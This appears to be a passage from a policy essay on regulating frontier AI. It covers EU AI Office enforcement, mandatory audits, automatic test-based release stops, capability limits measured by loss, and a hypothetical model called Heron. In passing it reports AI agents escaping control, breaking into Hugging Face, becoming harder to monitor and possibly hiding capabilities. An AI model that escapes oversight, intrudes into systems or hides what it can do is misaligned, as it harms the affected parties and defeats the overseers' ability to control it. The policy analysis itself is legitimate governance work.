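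Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Commission should hear about such a model before its release. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also demand an evaluation before a model reaches the European market. This power is less certain, because a developer could refuse by citing the act's exemption for testing before a model goes on sale.

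The emergency power is clearer, because the procedural rules expressly let the Commission prevent a developer from putting a model on the market, even before opening formal proceedings. But the Commission must find both an apparent breach of the act and an urgent danger. A developer that had assessed its model carefully but reached the wrong conclusion could argue that it had not breached the act. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and that a serious risk remained.

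A developer might also challenge the power itself. The Commission adopted the rules under provisions that let it arrange evaluations and fining procedures. Article 93, the act's list of measures, does not include interim orders. No court has considered the point, and the rules have been in force only since 10 August.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office has so far stayed near the base of the pyramid. In guidance on its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office had held such dialogues for a year before August and expected to continue or intensify them.

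The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, so it doesn't have to rely only on what companies choose to send.

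On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies that it was "high time" to get their house in order, and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

In October the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that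 new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By then, 136 days had passed since OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released two new flagship models.

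The European Commission can move quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, apparently without first assessing the risks as the EU's Digital Services Act required. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and that August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, though TikTok gave up only a new feature in two countries. The Commission's case against X under the same act took almost two years to produce a fine.

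It is less clear whether the Commission would use its strongest powers against an American flagship model. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July. Developers know this, and may doubt that the Commission would carry out a threat to have a model withdrawn.

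Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups, European legislators and researchers that urges the EU to use every enforcement step if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want officials to verify what developers declare about their computing and test results. Without such checks, a developer can look cooperative by sending reassuring figures.

### A prohibition that nobody has used

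The EU does not rely on duties alone, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and such an order counts as a prohibition. The EU's successes are therefore not evidence that duties work where no authority can reverse a release. This is true even if the Commission never gives such an order, because a developer that adds safeguards after a friendly conversation with the AI Office knows that an order could follow.

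In the year before August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them, which was closer to a regime without prohibitions. During that time, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. If developers now grant access within days, the new powers will be a likely reason. But the Hugging Face break-in just before those powers began gave developers another reason to cooperate, so nobody will be able to separate the two effects cleanly.

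The regime is also far from licensing, because a model stays on the market if the AI Office is overworked or unconvinced. Supporters of disclosure can fairly point out that most developers will never receive an order, though supporters of prohibition can reply that the disclosures matter because an order is possible.

### Outside audits of a developer's own rules

Other designs would rely less on an official's willingness to act. In one, outsiders would check before each release whether the developer had obeyed its own stop rules, and the release would be forbidden if it had not. Illinois will require a yearly audit, but the auditor's findings will not delay a release.

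Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI. Because they would work inside the company every day, they could notice a broken rule long before a yearly auditor would.

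A law would mainly prevent the company from ending the arrangement or withholding the evidence from an authority. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR listed which important evidence it could discuss despite the redactions and which it could not, but readers still had to trust METR's judgement. Under a compulsory audit, the auditor could send the full version to a regulator and publish a redacted one.

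Compulsory audits would make it harder for a developer to ignore its own rule or interpret it loosely. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide before the launch whether OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards. But the company could still weaken the rule unless the law set a minimum standard.

### Automatic stops

A law could also state in advance that a particular test result stops a release, whatever the developer or the regulator thinks of it. American stock exchanges have a similar rule that halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. The halt began automatically four times in March 2020, so nobody had to decide at the time whether the panic was justified.

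An AI version might forbid the release of any model that enables amateurs to complete certain steps in making a pathogen, or that breaks into a set number of well-defended test systems without help. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking already works somewhat like this, but OpenAI wrote it, interprets it and can change it. A law like this would be a narrow prohibition and, unlike SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, would not require a court to decide how much danger was too much.

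The stock-market rule works because everyone can see the index and no single trader controls it, but AI developers run most of their own tests. A similar rule for AI would also need regular updates as tests became too easy, and it would let through any dangerous model that passed. Having outsiders run the tests and keep some of them secret would be safer.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

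Like a licence, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but at a fixed level of capability instead of at every release. It could also restrain training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Altman and Brockman argue that companies must share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped.

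OpenAI's proposal to limit AI lacks the details that would make it a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did write that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits".

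They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 in this example. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Developers can measure either at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

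OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores the week before, even though they showed competitors where it stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for such a measure. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts that it is exactly right but prefers it to counting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has that weakness.

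Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains these drawbacks in detail.

The main drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

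Kaplan also argued that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train.

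These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's idea, which Kaplan himself describes as using "loss and other measurements". Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those are closer to the dangers but harder to measure, particularly if a model can hide what it can do. Loss has the advantage that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a regulator could apply a limit before the dangerous model exists.

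### Heron under the four designs

The company that makes Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, estimates its risk at 1 in 10,000 and accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. Suppose the outside laboratory's estimate of 1 in 100 is correct. The company finishes testing on 1 March and plans to release Heron on 1 April.

In the EU, the AI Office knows that Heron exists but may not receive the company's safety report until release day. If it learns of the laboratory's estimate only then, and works at the fast pace assumed above, it can request a withdrawal on 27 May. If a tester uses the whistleblower channel on 1 March, the office has a month to find an apparent breach and block the release. The company's dismissal of the laboratory's estimate might count as one, but the office would have to act far faster than it has so far.

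Even an audit finished before 1 April might not help, because the company has obeyed its own rule. The result would change if the rule, or a legal minimum for such rules, required the company to use the highest credible estimate.

An automatic stop applies regardless of the company's confidence. If Heron fails the pathogen test on 1 March, releasing it is illegal from that day, and nobody has to settle whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If Heron passes, the automatic stop offers no further protection.

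A capability limit might not apply to Heron, because a fairly ordinary model with extra training in biology could have an unremarkable loss and still be able to guide an amateur. If Heron did cross a limit, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, perhaps months before March. Who judged that proof would matter a great deal, because the company would certainly find its own proof sufficient.

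| Design | Who must notice the danger | Who must act | How soon | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with EU powers | The AI Office, or someone who warns it | The Commission | Before release with an early warning; otherwise weeks or months after | Blocked only if the office is quick |
| Audit of the developer's rules | The auditor, but only a broken rule | The developer, or an authority if it refuses | Before release, if the law says so | Released |
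| Automatic stop | Whoever runs the test | The developer; an authority enforces the ban | The day of the result | Blocked if it fails the test |
| Capability limit | Whoever measures capability | The developer must prove its safeguards; the proposal names no judge | Possibly before training ends | Probably unaffected |

A legislature could combine an automatic stop with the Commission's powers. A failed test would delay Heron's release for, say, 60 days while officials evaluated the model with full access, and they could then allow the release or extend the delay. A harmless model that failed the test would be delayed by two months instead of barred from the market. If a dangerous model passed, the AI Office would still depend on a warning from someone like Heron's worried tester, and on having enough staff to follow it up before release.
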